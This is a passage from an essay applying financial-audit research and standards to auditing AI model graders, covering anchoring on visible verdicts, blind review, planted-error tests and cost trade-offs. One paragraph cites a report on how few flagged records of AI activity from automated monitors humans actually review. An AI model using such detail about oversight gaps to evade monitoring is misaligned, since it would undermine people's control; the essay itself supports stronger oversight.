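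Earley and colleagues reduced management's influence on financial auditors by asking them to assess and write down how likely the weakness was to affect the financial statements and how large the effect would be. In an audit of a model grader, someone reviewing a program could similarly record how likely users are to trigger a fault and how much damage it would do before deciding whether the program passes.

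The remedy may have worked because management's classification did not directly answer either of the narrower questions. If so, the remedy may work less well with a grader that shows a separate score for every criterion, because the auditor would again see an answer to each question before judging it.

### Last year's ratings as the default

Financial auditors record their evidence and conclusions in workpapers, which some firms pre-fill with the previous year's entries. Bonner and Majors (2025), in *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects that Impair Auditors' Risk Assessment Accuracy*, tested how this affects the way auditors assess a client's risks. They gave 111 junior staff from several firms a description of a client's current situation and asked them to rate 19 risks from 1 to 5. Fourteen of the 19 risks had changed since the previous year.

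About half of the participants worked on forms that already contained last year's ratings and evidence, and the rest worked on blank forms. Everyone could look up last year's work in a separate file, so the groups had the same information and differed only in whether an untouched entry would keep last year's content or stay blank. The researchers also gave about half of each group extra guidance.

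| Form | Changed risks rated correctly, out of 14 | Unchanged risks rated correctly, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Filled in, no guidance | 7.39 | 4.57 |
| Blank, no guidance | 9.82 | 3.14 |
| Filled in, with guidance | 9.26 | 4.48 |
| Blank, with guidance | 10.11 | 3.89 |

For changed risks, a rating counted as correct if it moved in the right direction. Without guidance, staff with filled-in forms got 53% of the changed risks right, compared with 70% for staff with blank forms. Staff with filled-in forms did better on the unchanged risks, getting 91% right compared with 63%. If those percentages held for other clients, filled-in forms would produce more correct ratings overall unless more than about 62% of the risks had changed.

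The total is not the only thing that matters, though. If financial auditors miss an increase in risk, they may test too little and overlook a serious error in the accounts.

Bonner and Majors suggest three reasons why people keep a default. People may assume that the firm approves of it, they may expect to regret a mistake less if it comes from doing nothing, and keeping it takes less thought. The last two could apply to any review tool in which the grader's verdict stands unless someone edits it. The comparison of forms suggests that software for verdict-shown review could display the verdict but leave the auditor's own field blank, so that agreeing also requires an entry. This would remove the default and leave a record that someone had made a choice, though it would not remove anchoring.

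Reminders to be sceptical had not helped in an earlier experiment by Bonner, Majors and Ritter (2018). The new guidance was more specific. It told staff that their firm wanted them to get the direction of each change right and not worry about the exact number, and explained how correct increases and decreases would improve the audit. With filled-in forms, the guidance raised the average number of changed risks rated correctly from 7.39 to 9.26, and accuracy on unchanged risks hardly fell.

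The data are less decisive than Bonner and Majors' conclusion that the guidance fully removed the harm from filled-in forms. Among staff given the guidance, those with filled-in forms averaged 0.85 fewer correct ratings than those with blank forms. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 more correct ratings with filled-in forms to 2.3 fewer, so sizeable harm could remain. The guidance also told staff to concentrate on direction, which was what the researchers scored.

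### Knowing what a superior thinks

An opinion can influence people in the same way as a figure. In *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, Wilks (2002) asked financial auditors to judge whether a company could stay in business. Some learned the view of the partner, who leads the audit, before they evaluated the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who learned it beforehand interpreted individual items of evidence as more consistent with the partner's view, and their final judgments were also closer to it.

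As in the gross profit experiment, both groups had the information before they reached a conclusion. Simple obedience to the partner should have affected both groups, so it can't explain the whole difference. Learning the view early also changed how people read the evidence.

In a second experiment, Wilks asked financial auditors to predict this effect. They expected subordinates to agree with a superior, but didn't expect learning the superior's view earlier to increase that agreement. People who design an audit may therefore underestimate how much the order of information matters. Hiding the verdict is also not enough if the instructions include the project's lead engineer's opinion that the grader is highly reliable.

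*Predecisional Distortion of Information by Auditors and Salespersons* describes a related effect: people who lean towards one option interpret new information in its favour. Financial auditors did this less than salespeople, but making them accountable for their decisions, much as a supervisor's review would, did not reduce the distortion.

### Trusting a weak check because it agrees

Knowing the client's figure can also change how much people trust their own checks. In *Why Do Auditors Over-Rely on Weak Analytical Procedures?*, Glover, Prawitt and Wilks (2004) had seniors test a bank's interest income by multiplying its average loans for the year by an average interest rate. This check is weak because it combines different kinds of loan and ignores changes during the year. The researchers arranged the data so that some seniors found a gap of $146,200 from the client's figure, well below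 the $525,000 that counted as serious, and others found a gap of $792,300.

The procedure was identical, but seniors whose result agreed with the client's figure rated its strength at 3.9 out of 7 on average, while those who found a large gap rated it at 2.9. All of them then made a more detailed calculation, which suggested that the client's figure was wrong. When they rated the first procedure again, both groups gave it about 2.7 or 2.8.

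Closeness to the client's figure is some reason to think a method good, because serious errors in accounts are uncommon and the figure is probably close to the truth. This could justify the higher rating, but it means using the client's figure to judge the test of that figure, which is the circularity that an independent prediction should prevent.

Seniors may also welcome agreement. Glover and colleagues asked 68 other financial auditors which result they would rather see, and 56 preferred no significant difference, mostly because it meant less work. An auditor of a model grader may have the same preference, and may consider three quick tests of a program enough if the grader has passed it but too few if the grader has failed it.

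In a second experiment, half of the 84 seniors had to list one or more weaknesses of the procedure before they calculated the result. All 84 then got a result that agreed with the client. Those who had listed weaknesses rated the procedure at 3.3, compared with 4.1 for the rest. The same request made no significant difference to 90 accounting students, which suggests that it works by reminding people of what they already know. Auditors could write down what their tests might have missed before they see the grader's verdict, if they know enough about the work to answer.

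### How far the parallel with a model grader holds

Bell and Wright warn that management may shape a company's accounts to show the stable growth that investors look for, and they advise financial auditors to be sceptical. A model grader has no comparable motive, and the people auditing it may regard it as neutral. They might therefore defer to it more than financial auditors defer to management.

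Professional scepticism seems to have some effect. Kinney and Haynes describe several experiments in which financial auditors gave more weight to signs of trouble than to reassuring evidence. Their susceptibility to the client's figure is therefore more striking. But their scepticism also makes them an unusual group, so how much the client's figure sways them is a poor guide to how much a grader's verdict would sway the programmers or doctors who audit it.

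The two kinds of auditor also have different evidence. In an analytical procedure, a financial auditor estimates a total from related figures without examining the transactions behind it. Someone who audits a grader usually has the work itself. If the work is a program they can run, a visible verdict should influence them less than the client's figure influences a financial auditor. Scoring an essay against vague criteria is more like predicting gross profit, so the verdict should have more influence there.

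Financial auditors also have less control over what they see than a team auditing a model grader. Pike and colleagues consider it impractical to require auditors to make a prediction before looking at any of the current year's accounts. A team auditing a model grader can usually withhold the verdict with a simple software change.

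## Rules on independent review in financial auditing

Accounting rules often call for independence, but they seldom stop a reviewer from knowing the conclusion under review. Most of the relevant rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for audits of US public companies, and the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards many other countries use.

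### Two meanings of independence

People can be independent because they have no stake in the result, or because they don't know what someone else has concluded. Neither kind of independence guarantees the other. Outside consultants may not care whether a model grader looks good, but they can still defer to the verdicts on their screens. If they deferred half the time in the running example, they would report an objection rate of 4.75%, the same as the grader's own developers would if they deferred as often.

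The developers have a motive to favour the grader, but if they review a mix of passes and fails without seeing its verdicts, they can't easily act on that motive, because they would have to guess each verdict to agree with it. Hiding the verdict therefore also gives some protection against a conflict of interest. The protection disappears if the sample contains only passes, since a developer could then defend the grader by never objecting. It also disappears if the developer settles the disagreements and knows which judgment came from the grader.

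Four accounting procedures combine the two kinds of independence in different ways.

| Procedure | Who gives the second judgment | Stake in the result | Sees the earlier figure or conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement quality review | A senior person outside the audit team | None in the client, but may work for the same firm as the team | Yes |
| Independent expectation for an estimate | The financial auditor | None in the client | Usually |
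| Blank confirmation request | A customer, bank or other outside party | Possible | Not on the request |
| Blind stock count | Often the company's own staff | Yes | No |

### Engagement quality review

The PCAOB's *AS 1220* requires someone outside the audit team to review the work before the firm lets the client use its audit report. The reviewer must be independent of the client and have the knowledge needed to lead the audit. A reviewer from the same firm must be a partner or hold an equivalent position. The reviewer should not make decisions for the team and, except at some firms, cannot have led either of the client's two previous audits.

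These rules stop reviewers from judging their own decisions or defending last year's conclusions. A reviewer who is a partner in the same firm still shares its interest in keeping the client. The standard allows a reviewer from outside the firm but doesn't require one.

The reviewer sees the team's conclusions, so this is a review with the verdict shown, done by someone with a limited stake. The reviewer's job is to evaluate the team's significant judgments by talking to its members and reading their documents. The reviewer may approve the report only if, after a careful review, they are not aware of a significant deficiency. The reviewer's records must identify the documents they read and explain what they did, but need not include an opinion formed before reading the team's. Amendments taking effect on 15 December 2026 do not change the paragraphs that set this objective and method.

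The IAASB's *International Standard on Quality Management (ISQM) 2, Engagement Quality Reviews* also covers who may act as a reviewer and how they carry out and document the review. The reviewer also works from the team's record of its significant judgments.

The reviewer needs to see this record, including both the team's evidence and its conclusions, to decide whether one supports the other. But under AS 1220, the reviewer also considers significant risks that the team did not identify, and reading the team's list first could make those harder to notice. Before opening the team's papers, a reviewer could write down the risks they would expect at such a company, which would make this part of the job judge-then-reveal review.

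O'Bannon (2023), in *PCAOB Report Highlights Rising Audit Deficiencies Related to Engagement Quality Reviews*, reports that 42% of the firms the PCAOB inspected in 2022 received a quality control criticism related to engagement quality reviews, up from 37% in 2020. This is a share of firms, so it doesn't measure how many of their reviews were poor or how many errors the reviewers caught or missed. The PCAOB inspects many smaller firms only every few years, so part of the increase could come from a change in which firms were inspected.

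Calculating reviewers' catch rate requires counting both the errors they caught and those they missed. Inspectors can find a missed error in a finished audit, but the team will usually have corrected a caught one before releasing the report. Suppose inspectors find 20 seriously deficient audits that reviewers had approved. The reviewers' catch rate would be 20% if they had stopped another 5, but 90% if they had stopped another 180. The PCAOB's *Engagement Quality Review* summarises a staff study that used inspections, enforcement cases, outside data and public comments, but calls the new evidence descriptive. A team auditing a model grader can avoid part of this problem by logging every objection, including those that lead to a correction before anyone reports the results.

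### Independent expectations for estimates

Some figures in a company's accounts are estimates, such as the value of a stake in a private business. Under the US standard on estimates, AS 2501, financial auditors can test them in three ways. They can examine how the company produced the estimate, look at later events that reveal what the item was worth, or develop an independent expectation and compare it with the company's figure. The international standard, ISA 540, offers much the same choice and allows financial auditors to express their own estimate as a single amount or a range.

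An estimate is "independent" here if financial auditors choose at least some of the methods, data and assumptions themselves, even though they may already know the company's figure. That knowledge matters because a small change in an assumption can change the result substantially. For example, an investment that will pay $5 million a year indefinitely is worth $50 million if the discount rate, which converts future income into a present value, is 10%, but only $40 million if it is 12.5%. A financial auditor who knows that the company chose $50 million may find 10% easier to accept. Financial auditors who estimate a range can likewise stretch it to include the company's figure if they know it.

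Financial auditors also know how accurate the client's earlier estimates were, because the rules require them to compare past estimates with actual outcomes. Bhattacharjee, Moreno and Wright tested whether this record affects how auditors read new evidence in *The Impact of Prior Estimate Accuracy and Evidence Strength on Auditors' Scrutiny*. They gave 63 senior financial auditors a client's valuation of an investment with no observable market price. The client justified its discount rate by comparing the investment with three other companies. The third had the rate most favourable to the client but was a poor match for the investment, or in some versions a very poor one.

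Some seniors learned that the client's valuations of earlier, unrelated investments had needed no material adjustment, while others learned that those valuations had needed material adjustment. Those who knew of the good record planned less scrutiny, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider appropriate. But they also rated the favourable comparisons as more reasonable and chose a discount rate closer to the client's preference. Their ratings did not differ detectably between the poor match and the very poor one, whereas seniors who knew of a bad record rated the very poor match lower.

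Part of the evidence that this was a mistake comes from ten audit partners, who assessed the comparisons without the client's history, then saw it and said it would not change their assessments. This is not strong evidence that the history should be irrelevant, because people who have just given an answer may be reluctant to say that a new fact would change it. The experiment also had no group of seniors without a history, so it can't separate leniency after a good record from severity after a bad one. Still, the seniors had to judge how similar two businesses were, and a company's good record doesn't make them more alike.

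A grader's past accuracy could have the same effect on its auditors. Someone who knows it was right 98% of the time last month may accept a weak explanation this month. The person planning the audit needs that figure to decide how many verdicts to sample, but the people judging the sample don't need it.

### Confirmation requests with a blank amount

Financial auditors often write to a client's customers or bank to confirm a balance. The PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, distinguishes three kinds of request. One states the amount and asks whether the recipient agrees. A blank form asks the recipient to supply the amount. A negative request states the amount and asks for a reply only if the recipient disagrees.

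According to the standard, a blank form may provide more reliable evidence than a request that includes the amount. Someone can approve a printed balance without looking anything up, but usually has to consult their own records to fill in a blank. This extra work may reduce the response rate, and the financial auditor then has to check more balances in other ways, such as by examining later payments or shipping documents. Under the standard, the financial auditor may choose either form.

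The follow-up checks affect which form finds more errors. Let *r* be the share of recipients who reply, *c* the share of wrong balances that their replies reveal, and *a* the share that the follow-up checks reveal when nobody replies. If the accuracy of a balance has no effect on whether the recipient replies, the share of wrong balances found is

*r*·*c* + (1 − *r*)·*a*.

The following example uses invented rates for 1,000 balances, of which 100 are wrong. Follow-up checks find 80% of the errors they encounter.

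| | Amount printed | Amount left blank |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who reply | 70% | 50% |
| Wrong balances that replies reveal | 50% | 90% |
| Errors found through replies | 35 | 45 |
| Errors found through follow-up checks | 24 | 40 |
| Total errors found, out of 100 | 59 | 85 |
| Follow-up checks needed | 300 | 500 |

The blank form finds 26 more errors but requires 200 more follow-up checks. Part of the gain comes from people who don't reply, because auditors follow up a missing reply with a good check but accept a careless "yes". If follow-up checks catch a larger share of errors than replies to the printed form do, but no larger a share than replies to the blank form, the blank form finds more errors in total, whatever the response rates. The printed form can find more when follow-up checks are poor. For example, if the checks found only 20% of errors and a quarter of people returned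 the blank form, the printed form would find 41 errors and the blank form about 38.

A financial auditor could measure how often recipients object to wrong balances by printing deliberate errors on some confirmation requests, counting the objections, and then telling the recipients the right balance. The test would have to include balances that are too high and too low, because a customer may be quicker to dispute a bill that is too high.

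A recipient may have seen the amount even if the request leaves it blank. A customer may copy the balance from the client's latest statement instead of their own ledger. Recipients may also have a stake in the answer, and under the PCAOB's standard, financial auditors should consider what they know about a recipient's motives and objectivity. A customer who is helping the client inflate its sales could fill in whatever figure the client suggested.

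Negative requests most closely resemble review software that records only corrections. Silence could mean that the recipient checked the balance and agreed, or that they threw the letter away. Under AS 2310, negative requests are therefore not sufficient evidence on their own. They may be enough alongside other procedures when, for example, the risk of error is low and the client's controls have passed testing, the balances are many, small and similar, or the financial auditor has good reason to expect few objections.

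Skimming thousands of visible verdicts may be useful after a blind audit has shown that the grader makes few errors. If a blind auditor skips an item or marks it "unsure", the team should send it to someone else. Auditors probably skip items that are also hard for graders, so dropping those items would bias the error estimate.

### Stock counts without the recorded quantity

In a blind stock count, workers receive a list of items and locations but not the quantities in the company's records. They write down what they find, and someone else compares their counts with the records. Under the main rules on stock, AS 2510 in the US and ISA 501 internationally, financial auditors observe and test the company's count. The rules do not require companies to hide the recorded quantities from the people counting, so blind counting is an optional control.

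Showing people the recorded quantity can distort even a simple count, because it affects when they check their work. Suppose a shelf holds 472 boxes but the records show 480. A worker who correctly counts 472 may suspect a mistake and recount, while one who miscounts and gets 480 will probably stop. Both may report honestly, but only the correct count gets checked again. An auditor who sees that the automated grader passed an item may likewise rerun a test that fails but accept one that succeeds. Hiding the verdict prevents this on the first attempt. The team can also choose items for rechecking at random, so that those where the auditor and grader agree may be rechecked too.

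A blind count can still miss stock that is absent from the list, so test counts have to run both from the records to the shelves and from the shelves to the records. Similarly, auditors who receive a grader's checklist with the marks removed should also write their own list of the task's requirements, in case the checklist omits one.

The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) includes revising the standards on stock counts and confirmations, with final versions due in early 2028.

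### The 2024 proposal to ban circular predictions

On 12 June 2024, the PCAOB proposed a new standard for analytical procedures, which compare a company's figure with a prediction. The standard, described in the PCAOB's *Substantive Analytical Procedures*, would stop financial auditors from developing the prediction using the company's own figure or information based on it. The PCAOB calls this practice "circular auditing".

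An example shows why the ban has to cover information based on the amount. Suppose a company records sales of $100 million and costs of $60 million, which gives a profit margin of 40%. A financial auditor who applies this margin to the costs will predict sales of 60 / (1 − 0.40), or $100 million. With recorded sales *S* and costs *C*, the general result is

*C* / (1 − (*S* − *C*)/*S*) = *S*.

The prediction always equals the recorded sales, even if true sales were only $90 million, so this check can never find an error. A margin from outside the current accounts would avoid the problem. If similar companies kept a third of their sales as profit, the prediction would be $90 million.

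The boundary is less obvious in other cases. A company's records of hours worked can help to predict its wage bill, unless someone calculated those hours from the wages. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents US public company auditors, supported modernising the standard but, in its *Comment Letter* (2024), asked the PCAOB to define "company's amount" more clearly and to distinguish it from other recorded balances and information that the company prepares.

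Teams that audit graders need to make the same distinction. Adding up a grader's marks for each criterion checks its arithmetic but not its judgment. A reference answer written by the grader, or a summary from an assistant that has read the verdict, also provides little independent evidence.

The proposed ban restricts the data financial auditors can use in a prediction, but it doesn't stop them from seeing the client's figure first. An auditor could build a prediction entirely from outside data and still lean towards that figure, as audit seniors did when they predicted gross profit. A supervisor could trace every input to an acceptable source without detecting this bias, so the ban would prevent only the most direct kind of circularity.

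An independent prediction can also be too vague to help. When it announced the proposal, the PCAOB said its staff had seen predictions too imprecise to reveal a difference from the recorded amount. In the example, a prediction of between $70 million and $110 million would be consistent with both the true and the recorded sales. Blind auditors with vague criteria have the same problem because they can defend almost any score.

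The PCAOB had not adopted the proposal by late 2026, and the existing standard, which dates largely from before the PCAOB took it over in 2003, remains in effect. *PCAOB updates agendas to reflect board priorities and stakeholder input* (Umesh, 2026) describes a new list of priorities that the board published in October after asking the public to help shape it for the first time. Analytical procedures are not on that list or among the active projects in the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, which covers developments up to November. The page does not rule out the board taking up more of its older standards later, so the proposal appears to be inactive but not formally withdrawn.

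The CAQ's *Public Policy and Technical Alert* (2026) reports that in August the IAASB proposed changes to its own standards on audit evidence, including the one on analytical procedures, with comments due by 15 December. The IAASB aims to finish the changes in late 2027.

### Using the rules in an audit of a model grader

Engagement quality review is a good model for checking the audit as a whole, but a poor one for checking individual verdicts. Someone outside the audit team could examine how the team drew the sample, whether the auditors could see the verdicts, why the adjudicator dismissed objections, and whether the reported error rate follows from the data. This reviewer needs to see the team's conclusions. If they also want to know whether the auditors missed errors, they should judge some items themselves without seeing the earlier answers.

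Under AS 1220, a firm also cannot let its client use the audit report until the quality reviewer approves. A developer could similarly wait for a reviewer's approval before using a grader to supply training rewards. That would give the reviewer some power to act on a problem while it is still easy to fix.

The rules on who may review need to be adapted somewhat. A two-year break for former audit leaders makes sense for annual accounts, but a developer may replace a grader several times in one year. The team could instead exclude anyone who worked on the grader's current or previous version. The people who wrote the grader's criteria may understand them best, so they could answer auditors' questions about what the criteria mean without judging the sampled work.

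Under AS 2310, financial auditors select the balances to confirm, send the requests directly and receive the replies themselves, so that the client can't interfere. Similarly, a grader's developers shouldn't be able to remove awkward items from the audit sample or see objections before the audit team has recorded them. These restrictions take little effort and guard against a kind of bias that hiding the verdict would not prevent.

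The accounting idea of materiality transfers less well. Financial auditors look for errors large enough to matter to someone who relies on the accounts, so they can tolerate a $10,000 mistake in a $100 million total. A small group of wrong verdicts can do damage far out of proportion to its size, as in the experiment on former-state capitals. A limit on the overall error rate would not have caught that problem, so the team also needs to look for clusters of similar errors.

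## Measuring deference inside an audit

How much auditors defer to an automated verdict depends on the people, the work and the interface, so a team can't learn from published experiments how much its own auditors defer. It can measure this by varying what the auditors see, or by giving them some verdicts it knows are wrong.

### Showing the verdict on a random half of the items

In the simplest experiment, software randomly shows or hides the verdict for each item. Any difference in objection rates between the two groups of items is due to the display or to chance. In the deference model, the deference rate is 1 minus the ratio of the objection rate with the verdict shown to the rate with it hidden. In the running example, that is 1 − 4.75/9.5, or 50%.

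Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two objection rates. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level, the team needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

items in each half. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. For 9.5% and 4.75%,

*n* = 7.84 × (0.0860 + 0.0452) / 0.0475² ≈ 456,

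or about 460 items in each half. Weaker deference takes far more items to detect.

| Deference rate | Objection rate, verdict hidden | Objection rate, verdict shown | Items needed in each half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 4.75% | about 460 |
| 30% | 9.5% | 6.65% | about 1,430 |
| 20% | 9.5% | 7.6% | about 3,400 |

Detecting deference takes fewer items than measuring it precisely. With 460 items in each half, the 95% confidence interval for the deference rate would run from about 18% to 70%, even if the results came out exactly as expected. Narrowing that to 10 points either side of 50% would take about 2,800 items in each half. A team that finds no significant difference should therefore report how much deference its sample could have detected.

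Each auditor should get some items with the automated verdict shown and some with it hidden. If one auditor sees every verdict and another sees none, a difference between them may only mean that one is stricter. Within one auditor's queue, strictness affects both halves equally. The queue also needs a mix of passes and fails to make the hidden verdicts harder to guess, though an auditor who sees half of the verdicts may still learn to predict the other half.

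The formula treats every judgment as independent, but one person's judgments tend to resemble each other. Beck and colleagues allowed for this when they planned their emissions experiment, using a factor of 1.25 that they had estimated from earlier annotations. The same factor would raise 460 items to 575. With only three auditors, more items still can't show how much a fourth would defer.

A regression can separate these influences. Dubois and colleagues recommend models in which each grader has their own level of strictness, and a team could extend one to include the display:

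log-odds of an objection = *a* + *b* × shown + *u* + *v* × shown,

where "shown" is 1 if the auditor saw the verdict and 0 otherwise. Here *b* is the average effect of the display, *u* is how far one auditor's strictness differs from the average, and *v* is how far that auditor's response to the display does. A large spread in *v* would mean that some auditors defer much more than others.

### Planting wrong verdicts

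Randomising whether auditors see the verdict is an inefficient way to measure deference because few verdicts are wrong. Among 460 of the grader's passes, only about 28 would be errors. This method also can't show whether the objections auditors dropped were sound or mistaken, unless an adjudicator settles the objections in both the half with verdicts shown and the half with them hidden.

A team can avoid both problems by planting verdicts that it knows to be wrong, hiding the verdict on a random half of those items, and comparing the catch rates. If auditors catch 80% of the errors with the verdict hidden and 40% with it shown, the same formula gives

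*n* = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) / 0.40² = 19.6,

or about 20 planted items in each half. That is 40 items instead of 920, but the approximation is rough with so few. A common correction for small samples raises the number to about 28 in each half. If auditors caught 16 of 20 with the verdict hidden and 8 of 20 with it shown, the interval for the deference rate would still run from about 11% to 72%. Having five auditors judge the same 40 items would not provide 200 independent results either, since an obvious fault is obvious to all five. It would help to show the verdict on each item to some auditors and hide it from others, so that the item's difficulty affects both conditions.

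In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on ten criteria, then showed them a model grader's scores and explanations. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the grader's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They warned participants that the grader could be wrong, but did not mention the planted errors.

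The participants objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores, and they revised few of their own scores. They caught 29% of the smallest planted errors and 55% of the largest. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts use the grader critically instead of accepting it wholesale. The participants could tell bad scores from good ones to some extent, but more than half of the planted errors drew no objection.

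Real errors might escape notice even more often. Dong and colleagues excluded 8 of their 34 planted errors because the experts had no clear consensus or the video alone wasn't enough to decide, and real errors include many such cases. The 44% catch rate was also measured with the verdict shown, so it doesn't measure deference by itself. To measure deference, we would also need to know how often the same people's blind scores had already contradicted the planted ones.

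The result can depend largely on which errors a team plants. Beck and colleagues' participants caught misspelt values far more often than figures that broke the definitions, so a team could make its auditors look vigilant or careless by planting one kind or the other. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. If a model grader has the same weakness, many of its false passes will be work with something missing, so the planted errors should include omissions.

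Human reviewers may not share that weakness, but they miss many omissions and many incorrect statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors of each kind.

The most realistic errors to plant are the grader's own past mistakes, once an adjudicator has confirmed them. Even these are probably easier to catch than average, because someone has already noticed them. The team should also include verdicts it knows to be correct. Otherwise an auditor who objects to everything will get a perfect score, a gap Litvak acknowledges in his own benchmark.

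Auditors may also learn to expect planted errors. Adding 40 errors to the running example would raise the share of wrong passes from 6% to nearly 10%, and auditors who notice may become more suspicious than usual. The test would then understate their deference in ordinary work. Planting a few errors at a time reduces this risk but takes longer. The team also has to remove the planted verdicts before it uses the audit's results to tune the grader or train a model.

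*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that AI companies report what share of deliberately planted flaws their reviewers miss. However, there may be little human review to test. According to the report, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. At that rate, a trial that randomly showed or hid the automated verdict on 920 items would take more than four months. Reviewers could check 40 planted items in one week, but would need 16 weeks if only one in twenty of the items they reviewed were planted.

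### Comparing first and final judgments

Judge-then-reveal review already records each auditor's judgment before and after they see the verdict, so the team can count withdrawn objections. In the earlier example, auditors withdrew 47 of their 95 objections, or 49%, with a margin of error of about 10 points. This estimate is much more precise than the one from randomised display, partly because each auditor's first judgment serves as the comparison for the second.

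The withdrawal rate doesn't include objections that auditors never make. An auditor who sees a pass from the start may stop looking before finding the fault, and comparing first and final judgments can't detect that. The rate is therefore a poor guide to deference in reviews that show the verdict first, as the experiment with veterinary radiologists suggested.

Some withdrawals also correct genuine mistakes, so an adjudicator has to settle them before the team can call any of them harmful.

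The wording of the second question matters too. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) had three trained annotators validate a model that graded answers to business-school cases. The annotators wrote their own criteria and scored each answer before they saw the automated criteria and score. Their scores correlated with the model's at only 0.54, and 40% were within ten percentage points of the model's. After seeing the model's scores, they rated 96% of them acceptable or mainly acceptable.

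Much of that jump could reflect tolerance rather than deference. Annotators can find a score acceptable without agreeing with it, and their own scores were within ten points of one another only 47% of the time. Patel and colleagues caution that their results do not establish exact agreement. To measure deference, annotators would have to give a new score on the original scale at the second screen.

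### A mixed scheme and what it costs

A team that wants both an error rate and corrections can split the audit. It estimates the error rate from a random subsample that auditors review without seeing the automated verdict, and shows them the verdict on the rest, where the aim is to fix mistakes.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives costs for human and model grading. At $60 an hour, people without specialist training took about five hours to grade 47 essays and four hours to grade 48 biology answers. That is $6.38 per essay and $5.00 per biology answer, while the model grader cost less than half a cent for each.

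For the 1,000 passes in the running example, suppose a blind judgment costs $6, a judgment with the verdict shown costs $4, and an adjudicator's decision costs $20. The adjudicator decides every objection. When a blind estimate is needed, the adjudicator also checks 100 passes chosen at random from those that blind auditors did not object to.

| | All blind | All with verdict shown | 300 blind, 700 with verdict shown |
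|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' judgments | $6,000 | $4,000 | $4,600 |
| Decisions on objections | $1,900 | $950 | $1,235 |
| Check of 100 passes without objections | $2,000 | – | $2,000 |
| Total | $9,900 | $4,950 | $7,835 |
| Errors caught by objections, out of 60, if auditors drop half of all objections | 48 | 24 | 31 |
| Errors caught by objections, out of 60, if they drop 20% of sound and 80% of mistaken ones | 48 | 38 | 41 |
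| Margin of error for the grader's error rate | 2.4 points | No blind estimate | 3.1 points |

The mixed scheme costs about a fifth less than reviewing everything blind and gives a somewhat less precise estimate. Whether it is a cost-effective way to find errors for correction depends on how auditors defer to the verdict. If they drop half of all their objections on the 700 passes with the verdict shown, each error found costs about $206, including adjudication. Reviewing those passes blind would cost more in total but only $165 per error. If the auditors drop mainly mistaken objections, showing the verdict lowers the cost to $129 per error.

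With these figures, showing the verdict cuts the auditors' cost by a third. If auditors who see it drop sound and mistaken objections equally often, showing it lowers the cost per error found only when they drop fewer than a third. The saving is uncertain, because Schroeder and colleagues found that suggestions from a language model made annotators more confident but no faster. If a judgment costs $6 whether or not the verdict is shown, dropping any equal share of sound and mistaken objections makes showing the verdict the more expensive way to find an error.

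If software chooses the 300 blind items at random, the mixed scheme is also a randomised experiment on showing the verdict. It has about a 72% chance of detecting 50% deference and requires no extra work. The team can then use the result to decide how to review the next batch.

The table leaves out the cost of mixing some of the grader's fails into the blind queue. Adding 300 fails would cost another $1,800 before adjudication, but it would also let the team estimate how often the grader rejects good work.

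### Reporting what the auditors saw

Several recent AI evaluations describe blind checks clearly. In *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026), three annotators judged answers in random order, under anonymous labels and without seeing the grader's output. The grader agreed with their majority on 89.3% of judgments, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) states that its annotators saw each image and a reference explanation "and nothing else", then lists what the researchers withheld, including the automatic score. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), which tests simulated legal witnesses, also states that annotators did not see the grader's scores, and it doesn't treat the automated measurements as validated where agreement was inadequate.

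Other evaluations showed auditors the verdict. For *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026), two annotators read 282 tutoring chats and marked whether they agreed with the grader's scores. *RobustMAD* (2026), a test of models that inspect industrial products, gave five experts the grader's score and explanation for 370 answers and reports 93.8% agreement. It says that blind scoring would reduce anchoring, but that giving each answer five related scores would tire the experts.

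That is a difficulty, but a blind pass or fail on each answer, or full blind scoring of a small subsample, would have been less work. *RobustMAD* tried to limit anchoring by choosing experts who had not helped to check the reference answers. Those experts still saw the score on their screens, so the 93.8% isn't comparable with the 89.3% from a blind check. *RobustMAD* does describe the procedure well enough for readers to see this.

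Whoever produces the reference labels may also defer to the AI. In *EduPanel*, a researcher settled the reference scores after reading the AI's commentary. The grader's average error was 0.55 points against those scores and 0.85 against a consensus of the experts' blind scores. The researcher's scores may be more accurate, but they are not independent of the AI, so Dong and colleagues rightly treat the blind comparison as the main one.

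Graders who use AI tools can also undermine a blind check. Dev and colleagues' report includes a detailed checklist on the human graders' training, pay and instructions, but gives conflicting accounts of what they were told about outside help. The main text describes instructions that discouraged using external resources, while an appendix describes the graders as "neither encouraged nor discouraged" from using the internet or AI. Readers therefore can't tell whether some of the human scores came partly from a language model.

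Raw agreement is hard to interpret even when auditors can't see the automated verdict. In *TraceDance* (2026), a panel of model graders agreed with people on 81.0% of pass or fail decisions. But people passed only 16.7% of the responses, so a grader that failed everything would have agreed with them 83.3% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.40 between the panel and the annotators and 0.31 between the two annotators. The rule for combining human labels also affects measured agreement. *Tiny Moves* counts an error in its consensus label only if both annotators flagged it, so if a grader flags an error that only one annotator flagged, it appears as a false alarm.

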